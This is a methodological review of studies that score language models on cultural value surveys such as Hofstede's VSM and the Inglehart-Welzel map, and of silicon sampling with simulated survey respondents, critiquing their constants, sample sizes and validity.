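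But the pattern varied by topic. On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model was much stricter than most populations and condemned them in nearly every language. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around those of Western countries. The paper also describes the model as more restrictive on these topics than people in non-Western countries, which is hard to reconcile with this clustering because those populations are usually less permissive than Western ones. On political violence, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did. A single measure of the model's distance from each country would have mixed these patterns together.

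### Individualism in advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage and challenging a manager, in versions for ten countries. Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each rating the country's average on a related survey question, converted to the same scale.

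The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), and Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey average (−0.43). Advice about women's careers and arranged marriage was the most individualist compared with local values. Advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

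He also separated the effect of language from the effect of naming a country. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

The overall gap of 0.76 is hard to interpret, because a 4 from a model that rates advice needn't mean the same as a survey average that converts to 4. Comparing gaps between countries avoids some of this problem, but each gap also depends on the country's survey score. The study lists overall survey scores of 1.94 for Nigeria and 4.07 for Japan. If the models gave everyone the same advice, with a score of 3.6, the gaps would be +1.66 and −0.47, similar to the reported ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data, but a negative gap can arise even if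 a model treats Japanese users like everyone else. To test for a stereotype, we would have to compare the advice given to Japanese users with the advice given to others.

A country's average answer may also be the wrong standard for judging a model's advice. A Nigerian who asks whether to refuse an arranged marriage is probably less committed to the custom than the average Nigerian, and might find the average Nigerian's answer no more helpful than the average Swede's.

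### What a distance can still tell us

A researcher can accept most of the objections so far and still defend measuring these distances. We can say that a newspaper's editorials are closer to one party's program than to another's without claiming that the newspaper is a voter or party member. Similarly, we can say that GPT-4o's answers are closer to the average views of Finns than to those of Jordanians without deciding what kind of thing GPT-4o is. Durmus and colleagues make roughly this kind of comparison when they measure whose opinions a model's answers resemble.

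This weaker claim requires less precise measurement. GPT-4o would have to move at least 1.95 units on the map, half the difference between its distances to Jordan and Finland, to be equally close to both. The largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing the tone was large enough, at 2.41 units for Mistral-7B. But on average, the friendly and combative tones moved models further toward self-expression and secular values, away from countries like Jordan. By contrast, a shift of less than 0.2 units could change the order of Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands.

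Findings also agree more on the general direction than on the exact positions. Studies with different questions, models and measures have found answers closer to Western averages, and all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including those from China, were in the self-expression half of the map. These studies share some weaknesses, since most rely on multiple-choice questions and many use only English. But no single choice of format or distance measure is likely to explain all their results.

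The defense covers only claims about averages. The distance of 4.10 doesn't measure how many Jordanians agree with GPT-4o. A large distance is also not enough reason by itself to change a model. GPT-4o-mini's answers are stricter on bribery than those of most populations, and few people would want its developers to correct that.

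## Scoring a model on culture-level dimensions

Hofstede's dimensions are even harder to apply to a single respondent than the Inglehart-Welzel map, because answers to the questions he checked barely correlate among individuals. Researchers nevertheless use his questionnaire to score language models.

The questionnaire is the Values Survey Module, or VSM. Hofstede released it for researchers who wanted to repeat or extend his comparisons of countries. The 2013 version has 24 questions that count toward the six dimensions, four for each, and six more about the respondent's gender, age, education, job and nationality. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), the four questions for power distance are:

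- **Item 2:** how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have a boss you can respect (1 = of utmost importance, 5 = of very little or no importance)
- **Item 7:** how important it would be that your boss consults you on decisions about your work (same scale)
- **Item 20:** how often, in your experience, subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (1 = never, 5 = always)
- **Item 23:** whether organizations should avoid giving subordinates two bosses at all cost (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree)

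The formula for the score is:

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + *C*

Here m07 is a country's average answer to item 7, and *C* is a constant the researcher chooses. If a country averages 2.4 on item 7, 1.8 on item 2, 3.0 on item 20 and 2.2 on item 23, its score is 35 × (2.4 − 1.8) + 25 × (3.0 − 2.2) + *C* = 41 + *C*.

These weights suit averages, not single answers. If one person's answer to item 7 changes from 2 to 3, her own power distance score rises by 35 points. In a sample of fifty people, the same change raises the item's average by 0.02 and the sample's score by 0.7 points. One person's score can lie anywhere from 240 points below *C* to 240 above it, while the published scores of China and the United States are only 40 points apart. If people's answers to each item have a standard deviation of one point and answers to different items are uncorrelated, one-person scores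 have a standard deviation of about 61 points. The standard error is still about 14 points for a sample of twenty and 9 for fifty.

### The constant and the need for matched samples

Suppose the first part of the formula gives 10 for a sample of Americans and 50 for a sample of Chinese people. With *C* = 30, the samples score 40 and 80, as in Hofstede's published table. With *C* = 0, they score 10 and 50. The difference is 40 either way because the same constant is added to both scores.

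Suppose a researcher has no human samples, only a language model for which the first part of the formula gives 10. With *C* = 30, the model's power distance score equals the American one, and with *C* = 70 it equals the Chinese one. To choose between them, the researcher needs the constant that puts new data on the same scale as the published scores. A matched sample of Americans would provide it, but the researcher has none and can't look the constant up. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) points out that the constants behind the published scores are not public.

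This is why Geert Hofstede BV requires matched samples and rules out single-country studies. Hofstede's samples were IBM employees in the same seven occupational categories, and Schwartz compared teachers with teachers and students with students.

In a 2013 article, Hofstede discussed a study that broke the rule. The researchers had surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates, and were surprised that the students' average scores differed from those of IBM's employees in Arab countries around 1970. Hofstede replied that their surprise "would only have been justified if the scores had been similar". He explained that new populations usually reproduce the differences between countries, but not the published scores. He considered the comparison among the seven groups of students more or less valid because those samples matched each other.

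Hofstede also objected to counting respondents when countries are the cases. In 2011, he complained to a journal about a study of 216 people from the United States and India that related his dimensions to personality. He wrote that, as a cross-cultural study, it had a sample of two. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, Chudzikowski, Fink and Mayrhofer (2011) defended their decision to publish it. They agreed that researchers should keep the country and individual levels separate, but rejected his claim that the dimensions are meaningless for individuals. They argued that if people absorb national values in childhood while their personalities form, we should expect some correlation between those values and personality, and the study had found small correlations.

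Such correlations don't solve the sample-size problem. With two countries there is only one difference to explain, however many people took part. Likewise, a study that runs each of two models a thousand times has a sample size of two if models are its cases.

### Do the 2013 scales work for countries?

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three of the six scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries and computed Cronbach's alpha from country averages. Alpha is close to 1 when a scale's items rise and fall together, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70.

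| | Alpha across countries | Correlation with published country scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Items 2 and 7 have the largest weights in the power distance formula, but neither correlated positively with the published scores. Item 23 had the highest correlation, at 0.54. It is the only one of the four items that resembles a question from Hofstede's original study, where the power distance scale had an alpha of 0.84.

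When others reported similar problems with the 1994 version, Hofstede replied that the scales must be reliable because the country scores were well established, and that poorly matched samples could be to blame. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated their analysis with a much more uniform group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and the alphas remained between −0.34 and 0.37. The differences between countries in their samples on another set of values also correlated at 0.65 with those in the World Values Survey. But most of the participants were students, who may have little experience of bosses, so the scales could work better among employees.

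Published scores are therefore a questionable target for a language model. If a model perfectly reproduced the answers of all 57 national samples, its scores would correlate with the published ones at only 0.17 to 0.28. A researcher unaware of this might wrongly conclude that the model represents culture poorly.

The published scores can also change. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes Hofstede scores, acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* that the American individualism score dropped significantly after a revision. It suggests that inequality has risen in the United States, or that Hofstede's IBM sample made the original score too high. A model could therefore become less "American" even if its answers stayed the same.

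### How studies of models have used the questionnaire

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) was one of the first studies to compare language models with Hofstede's data. The models came before chatbots and could only fill in missing words, so the researchers turned the survey questions into sentences with a gap. They used 13 languages to stand for cultures. The models' answers differed between languages but agreed only weakly with survey results.

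In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Masoud, Liu and colleagues gave the VSM to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They lacked the constants, so they checked only whether a model ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each dimension. This avoids the problem of *C*. The remaining rules required assumptions, so they averaged five runs per question, treated the models as having no gender or age, and assumed that a model answering in English was American.

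Kendall's tau measures how well the model's ordering of the countries agrees with the correct one, from 1 for the right order to −1 for the reverse. GPT-4 averaged 0.11 over the six dimensions, both when language stood for nationality and when the prompt named a country. But with only three countries, a random order is right one time in six, and random orders on all six dimensions would typically give an average about 0.26 away from zero. GPT-4's 0.11 is therefore no evidence that its answers reflected the differences between the countries.

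In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the United States and China. They gave each model the VSM survey in English and Chinese, and told it to be an average person, an average American or an average Chinese person. Each of the 36 combinations of model, language and persona completed the survey 20 times. They call each combination a population and cite the VSM manual's minimum of 20 respondents.

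The manual's minimum refers to twenty people. Luther and Brown set the temperature to 2 to imitate the variety of a human population, but they also reworded many questions to ask about "the average person", for example how often that person feels nervous. Repeated answers to such questions are estimates of an average, so they don't show how individuals differ. The high temperature may not have produced much variety either. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six of its combinations, and the simplest explanation is that its runs kept giving identical answers.

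Luther and Brown chose a constant for each dimension that puts the midpoint between the highest and lowest model scores at 50. On power distance, the scores run from 0 (GPT-4 answering in Chinese) to 100 (GPT-4.1 answering in English as a Chinese person). Without GPT-4.1, the highest score would have been 85.5, and the same rule would have raised every remaining score by 7.25 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, asked in English without a nationality, would then have been 10.25 points from the United States instead of 3, even though its answers were the same.

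Luther and Brown's main finding is that DeepSeek's models are closer to the United States than to China. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in English, the model's differences from the United States add up to 76 points across the six dimensions, and its differences from China add up to 245. To reverse that result, the constants would have to be off by at least 14 points on average, each in the direction that favors China. We can't rule out errors that large, because they chose the constants without data from matched Americans or Chinese people.

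*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, ran each combination 50 times and computed new constants from eight models. GPT-4.1's distance from the United States fell from 155 to 108, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from 69 to 97. The new constants alone could account for changes this large, because moving all six by eight points can change a total distance by up to 48. But the number of runs and details of the prompts also differed between the studies.

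### What could count as a society?

Hofstede compared countries, each with many respondents. A study of language models needs another unit of comparison, and researchers have used models, languages and nationalities assigned in the prompt.

We could treat each model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, as a society and its repeated runs as the members. This would be the closest parallel to asking what "culture" a model has. It would still require matching, and some of the questions have no clear meaning for a model. The uncertainty avoidance score, for example, depends partly on a question about the respondent's health, and the long-term orientation score partly on one about pride in being a citizen of one's country.

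Most studies also include too few models. *The Relationship Between Value Orientations and Personal Readiness for Activity in Youth* surveyed people in Russia, Kazakhstan and Latvia but could not test the VSM's reliability, because the test requires country averages and three were not enough. A study of three models would have the same problem.

When a model is asked the same questions in several languages, the translations may differ in meaning. On its *VSM 2013* page, Geert Hofstede BV offers versions in more than 20 languages and warns that it publishes them "without quality control". If a model's answers differ between the Arabic and English versions, the cause may be the translation rather than anything the model learned from Arabic texts.

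We can tell a model to answer as a young woman from Saudi Arabia and then as a young woman from the United States. The two personas differ only in nationality, which makes them more closely matched than the participants in any human study. If we look only at the difference between their scores, the constants in the scoring formula cancel.

Luther and Brown's first study allows such a comparison. The middle column below is the published Chinese score minus the published American score. The last column is the range of the same difference across their six models, answering in English as an average Chinese person and as an average American.

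| | Published difference | Difference in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +40 | −4 to +83 |
| Individualism | −71 | −93 to −9 |
| Masculinity | +4 | −7 to +70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | 0 to +51 |
| Long-term orientation | +61 | −22 to +22 |
| Indulgence | −44 | −117 to −17 |

All six models made the Chinese persona less individualist and less indulgent than the American one, as in the published scores. None made it less concerned with avoiding uncertainty, although China's published score is lower, and none came close to the published difference in long-term orientation. A single total distance would not show which national differences the models reproduced and which they missed.

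Asseri and Asseri planned their study around such differences. They tested JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. It answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender, and also without a persona. If **h** is the list of six published differences between Saudi Arabia and the United States, and **d** the list of JEV's differences, two numbers summarize the match:

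share covered = (**d** · **h**) / ‖**h**‖²

discrepancy = ‖**d** − **h**‖ / ‖**h**‖

The first measures how far JEV's answers moved in the published direction, and the second also counts movement in other directions. In English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference, but the discrepancy was 62%. The biggest error was on long-term orientation, where the Saudi personas scored 33 points below the American ones, although Saudi Arabia's published score is 10 points higher. JEV gave the Saudi personas more national pride, which the VSM counts toward short-term orientation.

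Without a persona, JEV's profile was closer to its American personas (62 points away) than to its Saudi ones (111 points). This comparison also does not depend on the constants. But JEV differed from the American personas mostly in ways unrelated to the difference between Americans and Saudis, so calling its profile American would be misleading.

A study like this measures what a model has learned about differences between nationalities, so it treats the model as a source of information about societies rather than as a society itself. Post-training may weaken the differences the model has learned. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) argues that both post-training and fine-tuning on survey data erase variation between cultures.

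### Galton's problem

If models are the cases, they also need to be reasonably independent of each other. Anthropologists call the lack of such independence Galton's problem. In 1889, Edward Tylor presented correlations between customs in some 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases. Neighboring peoples copy each other's customs or inherit them from common ancestors, so ten societies with the same marriage rule may all have gotten it from one source.

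Language models are related in similar ways. Developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a successor of DeepSeek-V3, and Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same base model. Related models can still give different answers, as those two versions did when asked how proud they were of their nationality. The version trained for Chinese chat answered "very proud" when responding as an American, a Chinese person and an Arab. The English version answered "not very proud" as an American and gave no answer as a Chinese person or an Arab.

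Luther and Brown's second study counts its eight models, each with seven prompts, as 56 populations, far more than the ten that they say Hofstede recommends. We can estimate what related cases are worth. If *n* cases all correlate with each other at ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent cases:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between cases, ρ, is 0.5, eight models provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 56 populations as much as 1.96. At this correlation, the effective number never exceeds two, however many cases we add. The true ρ is unknown, and it will differ between questions.

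The best evidence that models resemble each other more than people do comes from the work behind Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of people's choices between model responses. That work compared about 15,000 people from five countries with 21 leading models, and found that the people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses. The similarity among models may also explain why, in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France when told to be French. These eight results may not be independent, because the models could have learned the same mistaken picture of France from the same texts. A badly chosen constant could also have moved all eight in the same direction.

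### Separating five sources of variation

A model's score on a dimension can depend on the model, the language, the persona, the wording of the prompt and the run. To find out how much each contributes, a study has to vary all five. It could work as follows:

1. Select models from many developers and record which ones share a base model, so that the analysis can treat them as a family.
2. Give every model every persona in every language, including a condition with no persona. Make the personas identical except for nationality.
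3. Write several versions of the prompt in each language. These are nested within languages, because a translated prompt is never quite the same prompt.
4. Repeat each version several times. These runs are nested within one combination of model, language, persona and prompt.
5. Estimate the variance that each source adds, as well as the variance from combinations, such as a model that changes its answers only in Chinese.

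The number of runs matters less than most researchers assume, because repeating a prompt cannot average out the effect of its wording. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts and another 10 between runs of the same prompt. With 50 runs of one prompt, the standard error is √(100 + 100/50), or about 10 points. With the same 50 runs split evenly across five prompts, it is √(100/5 + 100/50), or about 4.7.

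No study described here varies all five. Asseri and Asseri came close, with 24 personas, two languages, eight formulations of the request and 30 runs of each prompt. They found that 99.7% of the variance in answers lay between prompts rather than between repetitions, so they treated matched personas as their cases. But they tested only one model, which doesn't generate text and has no temperature setting, so a chatbot's answers may vary more between runs.

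Luther and Brown's first study has several models, languages and personas, though only one wording of the prompt in each language. Splitting the variance of its 36 scores on two dimensions gives a rough idea of the rest:

| Source | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 15% | 33% |
| Persona (none, American or Chinese) | 33% | 15% |
| Language | 4% | less than 1% |
| Combinations of these | 49% | 52% |

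About half of the variance comes from combinations. Language hardly matters on average for power distance, but only because its effects on different models cancel out. Without a nationality in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 11 in English and 93 in Chinese, while GPT-4 scored 57.5 in English and 0 in Chinese. The question of how much power distance GPT-4.1 has therefore has no single answer, even before we ask which country it resembles. (The percentages depend on which models and personas the study included, and the combinations also contain what is left of the variation between runs.)

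A larger share for models would show that models differ reliably, but not that power distance exists among them. That would also require the four items to rise and fall together across models, the test Hofstede applied to countries. With eight independent models, two unrelated items will correlate beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty. Such chance correlations are more likely when the models are related, so a convincing test would need dozens of models from many separate families, and there may not be that many.

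## Do many simulated respondents add up to a population?

Researchers who need more cases than there are models can get them from a single model by having it answer as a different persona each time. In silicon sampling, they treat these answers as a survey. If the model has learned how a population's values vary, the simulated sample should match real people on three things at once:

- the averages, such as which values people rate highest
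- the spread, or how much people differ from each other
- the correlations, or which answers go together in the same person

As in the comparisons with countries, a sample can pass one of these tests and fail the others. When the personas describe real people, researchers can also check whether each simulated person answers like the real person it is based on.

### One value per persona

Rozen and colleagues tested averages and correlations by giving Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model saw all 57 items in one conversation, so its answers could depend on each other. They ran each prompt 300 times and treated each run as one respondent.

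The researchers turned the correlations between the 19 values into a map, as Fischer and colleagues had done for persons and countries, and rotated it to fit the human map for comparison. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remain between the two maps, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | What it tells the model about the persona | Misfit to the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
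| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Generated persona | A short description that the model wrote earlier | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Name | A title and a surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Value anchor | One thing the person cares about, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The average responses from many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt. It ranked following rules first and caring for close people 18th, while humans ranked caring for close people first and following rules 16th.

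The poor structure found with the basic prompt is weak evidence about what the models have learned. Runs with that prompt hardly differed, and as with Zheng and colleagues' repeated sorts, the differences may be mostly noise, which we wouldn't expect to form a circle.

### Does the circle come from people or from the meanings of words?

The value anchor may succeed because anchoring one value also affects the scores of the others. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value scored highest and its neighbors on the circle scored nearly as high. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, scores then fell with distance in a wave-like pattern.

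This pattern is enough to produce the whole circle. Let θ_i be the angle of value *i* on the circle and θ_a the angle of the anchor, and suppose that a persona's score for value *i* is cos(θ_i − θ_a). If the anchors are spaced evenly around the circle, the average of cos(θ_i − θ_a) · cos(θ_j − θ_a) over all personas is ½ cos(θ_i − θ_j), and the variance of each score is ½. Dividing one by the other gives:

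correlation between values *i* and *j* = cos(θ_i − θ_j)

Neighboring values then correlate at close to +1 and opposite ones at −1, as on a perfect circle. A model can produce this pattern just by judging how close two values are in meaning. Anyone who understands English can guess that a person devoted to obeying rules will care about customs and not much about thrills. The circle may therefore reflect the meanings of value words rather than anything the model has learned about how people differ. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of Schwartz's theory.

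The prompts that mention no value offer a partial check. With names alone, Gemma 2 9B reached a misfit of 0.12 at a temperature of 0.7, almost as good as its 0.11 with value anchors. A surname doesn't specify any values, so the model must have supplied the differences between personas itself. But Gemini's misfit with names was 0.57 or more. Even with names, a model that rates an item about tradition highly can see that rating when it rates the next similar item.

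A better test would use values that are neighbors on the circle but not close in meaning, such as security (wanting to be safe) and power (wanting to give orders). If personas anchored on power also rated security highly, similarity of meaning would be a poor explanation.

Another study found the circle without any sample of respondents. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' responses to 26,334 real user queries, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response expressed a given value. They then computed a direction for each value:

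value direction = average activations when the response expresses the value − average activations when it does not

They did this once for ordinary responses and once for responses to prompts that told the model to prioritize the value, then extracted what the two directions shared. In Qwen2.5-7B, a two-dimensional map of the ten shared directions captured 72.5% of the variation among them. The values clustered into Schwartz's four broad groups, and the arrangement fit his circle better than chance. Adding a value's direction to the model's activations raised its questionnaire score for that value by about two points on the six-point scale, on average over five languages.

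This supports the explanation based on meaning, because a single network can contain the circle without simulating a population. But "meaning" has to be understood broadly here, since the directions come from whole responses to users, including many that the model wrote without any instruction about values. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also have contributed to the pattern. If it tends to detect benevolence wherever it detects universalism, the two directions will be similar whatever the model does.

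### The benchmark and the replication

The human map combines 49 cultural groups. If the researchers pooled everyone without first subtracting each group's averages, the correlations reflect differences between groups as well as differences between people. The effect should be small. For example, if two values correlate at −0.40 within groups and −0.80 between them, and 8% of the variance lies between groups, as in the European data, the pooled correlation is −0.43. The map therefore mostly describes individuals, and Fischer and colleagues found that values have a similar structure across individuals and across groups.

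Pooling is a bigger problem for the averages. Countries largely agree on which values matter most, so a model that matches the pooled ranking could be simulating almost any of the 49 groups, or none in particular.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, replicated the main result with seven other models, a 40-item questionnaire and ten values. Rozen worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent. A typical prompt began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The models scored between 71 and 88, where the score is 1 minus the misfit, multiplied by 100.

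They also varied the makeup of the simulated population. Giving all ten values equal weight produced an average score of 79.4. The best mix, which scored 82.8, weighted the values by how many people put each one first and used runs without a value prompt for the 53% of people who supposedly have no dominant value. That percentage is close to the highest that Witte and colleagues found in any country. Across their whole sample, the share was about a third.

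The small gain shows that this test depends little on who is in the population. With equal weights, a tenth of the simulated people are devoted to power, whereas Witte and colleagues found at most 1.9% in any country. A sample can therefore have nearly the right correlations even when its mix of people doesn't match that of any society.

Yehudai and colleagues also compared how values relate to behavior in models and in people, using five more questionnaires and games. The correlations in the models' answers resembled the human ones, with an average agreement of 0.78 for a charity game and 0.39 for a scale of helping and sharing. This comparison tests more than the circle of values, but here too the meaning of a value suggests how a persona will answer, since one who loves "control or dominance over people" will presumably not describe herself as generous.

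### Personas of real people in 30 countries

Wang described real respondents to the European Social Survey, 685 from each of 30 countries, and had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 questions in their place. The models' answers can therefore be compared with the respondents' own, which isn't possible with invented personas. The full description of each respondent had 20 facts, including education, income, political orientation and household size. The questions cover topics such as trust, immigration, health and life satisfaction, so they measure attitudes and circumstances rather than values in Schwartz's sense.

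The main results for Qwen, when it answered in the first person, were as follows. All correlations are medians.

| | Simulated answers | Comparison without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real averages across the 30 countries | 0.44 | 0.55 (average of neighboring countries) |
| Typical error in a country's average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.180 | 0.056 (average of neighboring countries) |
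| Correlation with real people within a country | 0.028 | 0.210 (regression on five demographic facts) |
| Spread, as a share of the human standard deviation | about 0.6 | – |

To find out where the correlation across countries came from, Wang added and removed parts of the description. Adding the country's name to age, birth year and gender raised the correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. The country's name alone did equally well, while the full description did worse, at 0.44. Adding political and socioeconomic facts to the short description lowered the correlation, even though such facts should help to predict people's attitudes.

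Naming a country helps only if it is the right one. On the questions where higher numbers mean more of what the question asks about, the full description reached 0.56 with the true country, 0.40 with no country and 0.34 with a wrong one. Wang concludes that the name triggers an assumption about the country that personal details do not revise. The assumption could come from published surveys, from what people write about a country online, or from stereotypes, and his experiments can't show which.

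A simulated sample can get countries partly right and individuals almost entirely wrong because averaging removes most of the random noise in individual answers. When Wang reran the simulation, he found that about 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random noise. Averaging over 685 people shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about 26, so the country's average mostly reflects the model's assumption about that country, and the simulated people add almost nothing to it.

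A closer match to a country's averages also doesn't predict a closer match to its people. Across the 42 questions, the model's averages correlated with the real averages at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But the average correlation with real individuals was 0.014 for Switzerland and 0.077 for Israel, which was the highest of the 30 countries.

Some of the failure comes from the response scale. On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. Ten of these were among the 13 questions where a higher number means less of what the question asks about, as when 5 means "disagree strongly". Human respondents saw labeled answers, but on most questions the model saw only a range such as "1-5". Wang repeated 22 questions with the ends of the scale described in words. The country's name then improved the ranking on most of the reversed questions instead of making it worse,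 and the correlation within countries rose from 0.010 to 0.079. That is a large improvement, but still far below the 0.210 that a simple regression achieves. (The regression has an advantage, because Wang fitted it to the survey answers.)

Averaging neighboring countries provides a comparison that is hard to dismiss. This method estimates Norway's trust in the police, for example, from the averages of other countries in the region. It ranks countries only about as well as naming the country in the prompt does, but it estimated the actual level more accurately on 41 of the 42 questions. It requires survey data from the neighbors, which most researchers who compare countries already have.

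Larger models might do better than Wang's two, but the evidence so far suggests a modest gain. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models answer as 5,000 respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, each described by up to about 40 facts. The models gave the respondent's exact answer 33% to 39% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since always choosing the most popular answer would usually beat it too. Making one model ten times larger raised its accuracy from 33.4% to 37.2%.

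Simulated respondents can match a country's overall figures but misrepresent subgroups, such as young women or retired men. Suppose 70% of men and 30% of women support a law. A model that gives 50% for both gets the total right but is wrong about each group. Wang cites *ChatGPT is not a man but Das Man* (2025) among studies in which simulated data matched overall statistics but not the patterns across variables and subgroups. "Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in "they say".

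### Can a model beat a statistical recipe?

A psychometric audit checks whether a set of answers as a whole behaves like a real questionnaire dataset. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, audited 37 models using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey's 68 items cover work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change, so this study doesn't measure values either. Each model answered as 100 of the employees, given 11 facts about each person.

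The researchers combined five comparisons into one score from 0 to 1. It covers the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, the reliability of a scale, differences between groups, and an indirect effect in which attitudes influence performance through engagement.

They also scored artificial respondents drawn from a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly the items correlate. To make the comparison fair, they fitted it only to the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate.

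- Real answers of the 100 employees: 0.886
- Copula fitted to the other employees: 0.824
- Best model, MiniMax M3: 0.814

The best model therefore only matched the copula, which uses no language model, and the other 36 scored lower. The copula learned from the real answers of 163 colleagues, while the models had only the descriptions. But giving the copula the same 11 facts hardly improved it, so the facts seem to contain little that a better model could have used.

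A high score doesn't show that a model is almost as good as real people. In a follow-up study in October, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored each sample against the 100 employees alone. A second group of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, and the best model scored 0.84. Because a model can outscore real people on this test, the test is too noisy at this sample size to rank the best models against people.

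Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a classifier to tell simulated answer sheets from human ones. Given one of each, it picked out the simulated sheet about 99% of the time for the median model, but it could not detect sheets generated by the copula at all.

The simulated answers varied too little and were too consistent. In the October study, which covered 47 models that write their answers as text, the median model's answers to an item varied about half as much as people's, close to Wang's figure of 0.6. Yet the average correlation between its items was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the same 100 people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may infer that a persona is hardworking and then rate everything about work accordingly. Real employees can be diligent with their own tasks and still avoid helping colleagues. The older models that Sühr and colleagues tested also failed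 to reproduce the structure of personality tests when playing 100 personas.

The problem persists in newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines. In eight, the newest model scored lower than its predecessor, and in five of those eight the drop was larger than chance could explain. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score of all 47 models. They suspect the cause of the lower scores is post-training that favors moderate answers, but they did not test this.

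### Are answer probabilities shares of people?

The October study also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, like the JEV model that Asseri and Asseri used.

Suppose a language model is told about a 40-year-old manager and gives "agree" a probability of 40%. This could mean that 40% of managers like her would agree, or that this one manager is undecided and would agree four times out of ten. People mostly give similar answers when they retake a survey, so probabilities that describe one person should be more concentrated on a few options than probabilities that describe a group.

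Entropy measures how widely probabilities are spread. On this survey, it ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1.69, when all options are equally likely. Real employees' answers had an average entropy of 1.36 and the decision models had a median of 1.37, so in this respect a decision model's probabilities look like those of a population. When ordinary chat models answered 20 times as the same employee, the median entropy was only 0.32, so their repeated answers look like those of one person with firm views.

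The right amount of spread doesn't make the shares correct. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore scored the probabilities as forecasts of what each employee had actually answered, using the ranked probability score:

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)² / (*K* − 1)

Here *K* is the number of options, F_k is the forecast probability of an answer at or below option *k*, and O_k is 1 if the real answer was at or below *k* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a near miss adds less to the score than a distant one. For example, if a model gives three options probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.065 if the person chose the second option and 0.265 if she chose the third.

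All 14 models scored 6% to 55% worse than a forecast that ignores the person and uses the answer frequencies of other employees. Most of this loss came from the models' average probabilities, which were much closer to the real frequencies than single rounded answers were, but still clearly off. A probability of 40%, read as the share of similar managers who agree, is often wrong.

The age, education and position given in the description also help very little in predicting how someone answers such questions. A regression that learned from 163 real people improved on the plain frequencies by only 1.0%. A model that confidently gives each persona a distinct set of answers therefore has to make up most of the differences.

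Getting the share of people who give each answer right is not enough to build a population, because the correlation between answers can still be lost. In the earlier example, where a 70% group mostly agrees with two statements and a 30% group mostly disagrees, 69% of people agree with each statement, and 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 58% agree with both. If we draw each answer independently, with a 69% chance of agreement, the average and spread for each statement are still right, but only 0.69² = 48% of the simulated people agree with both.

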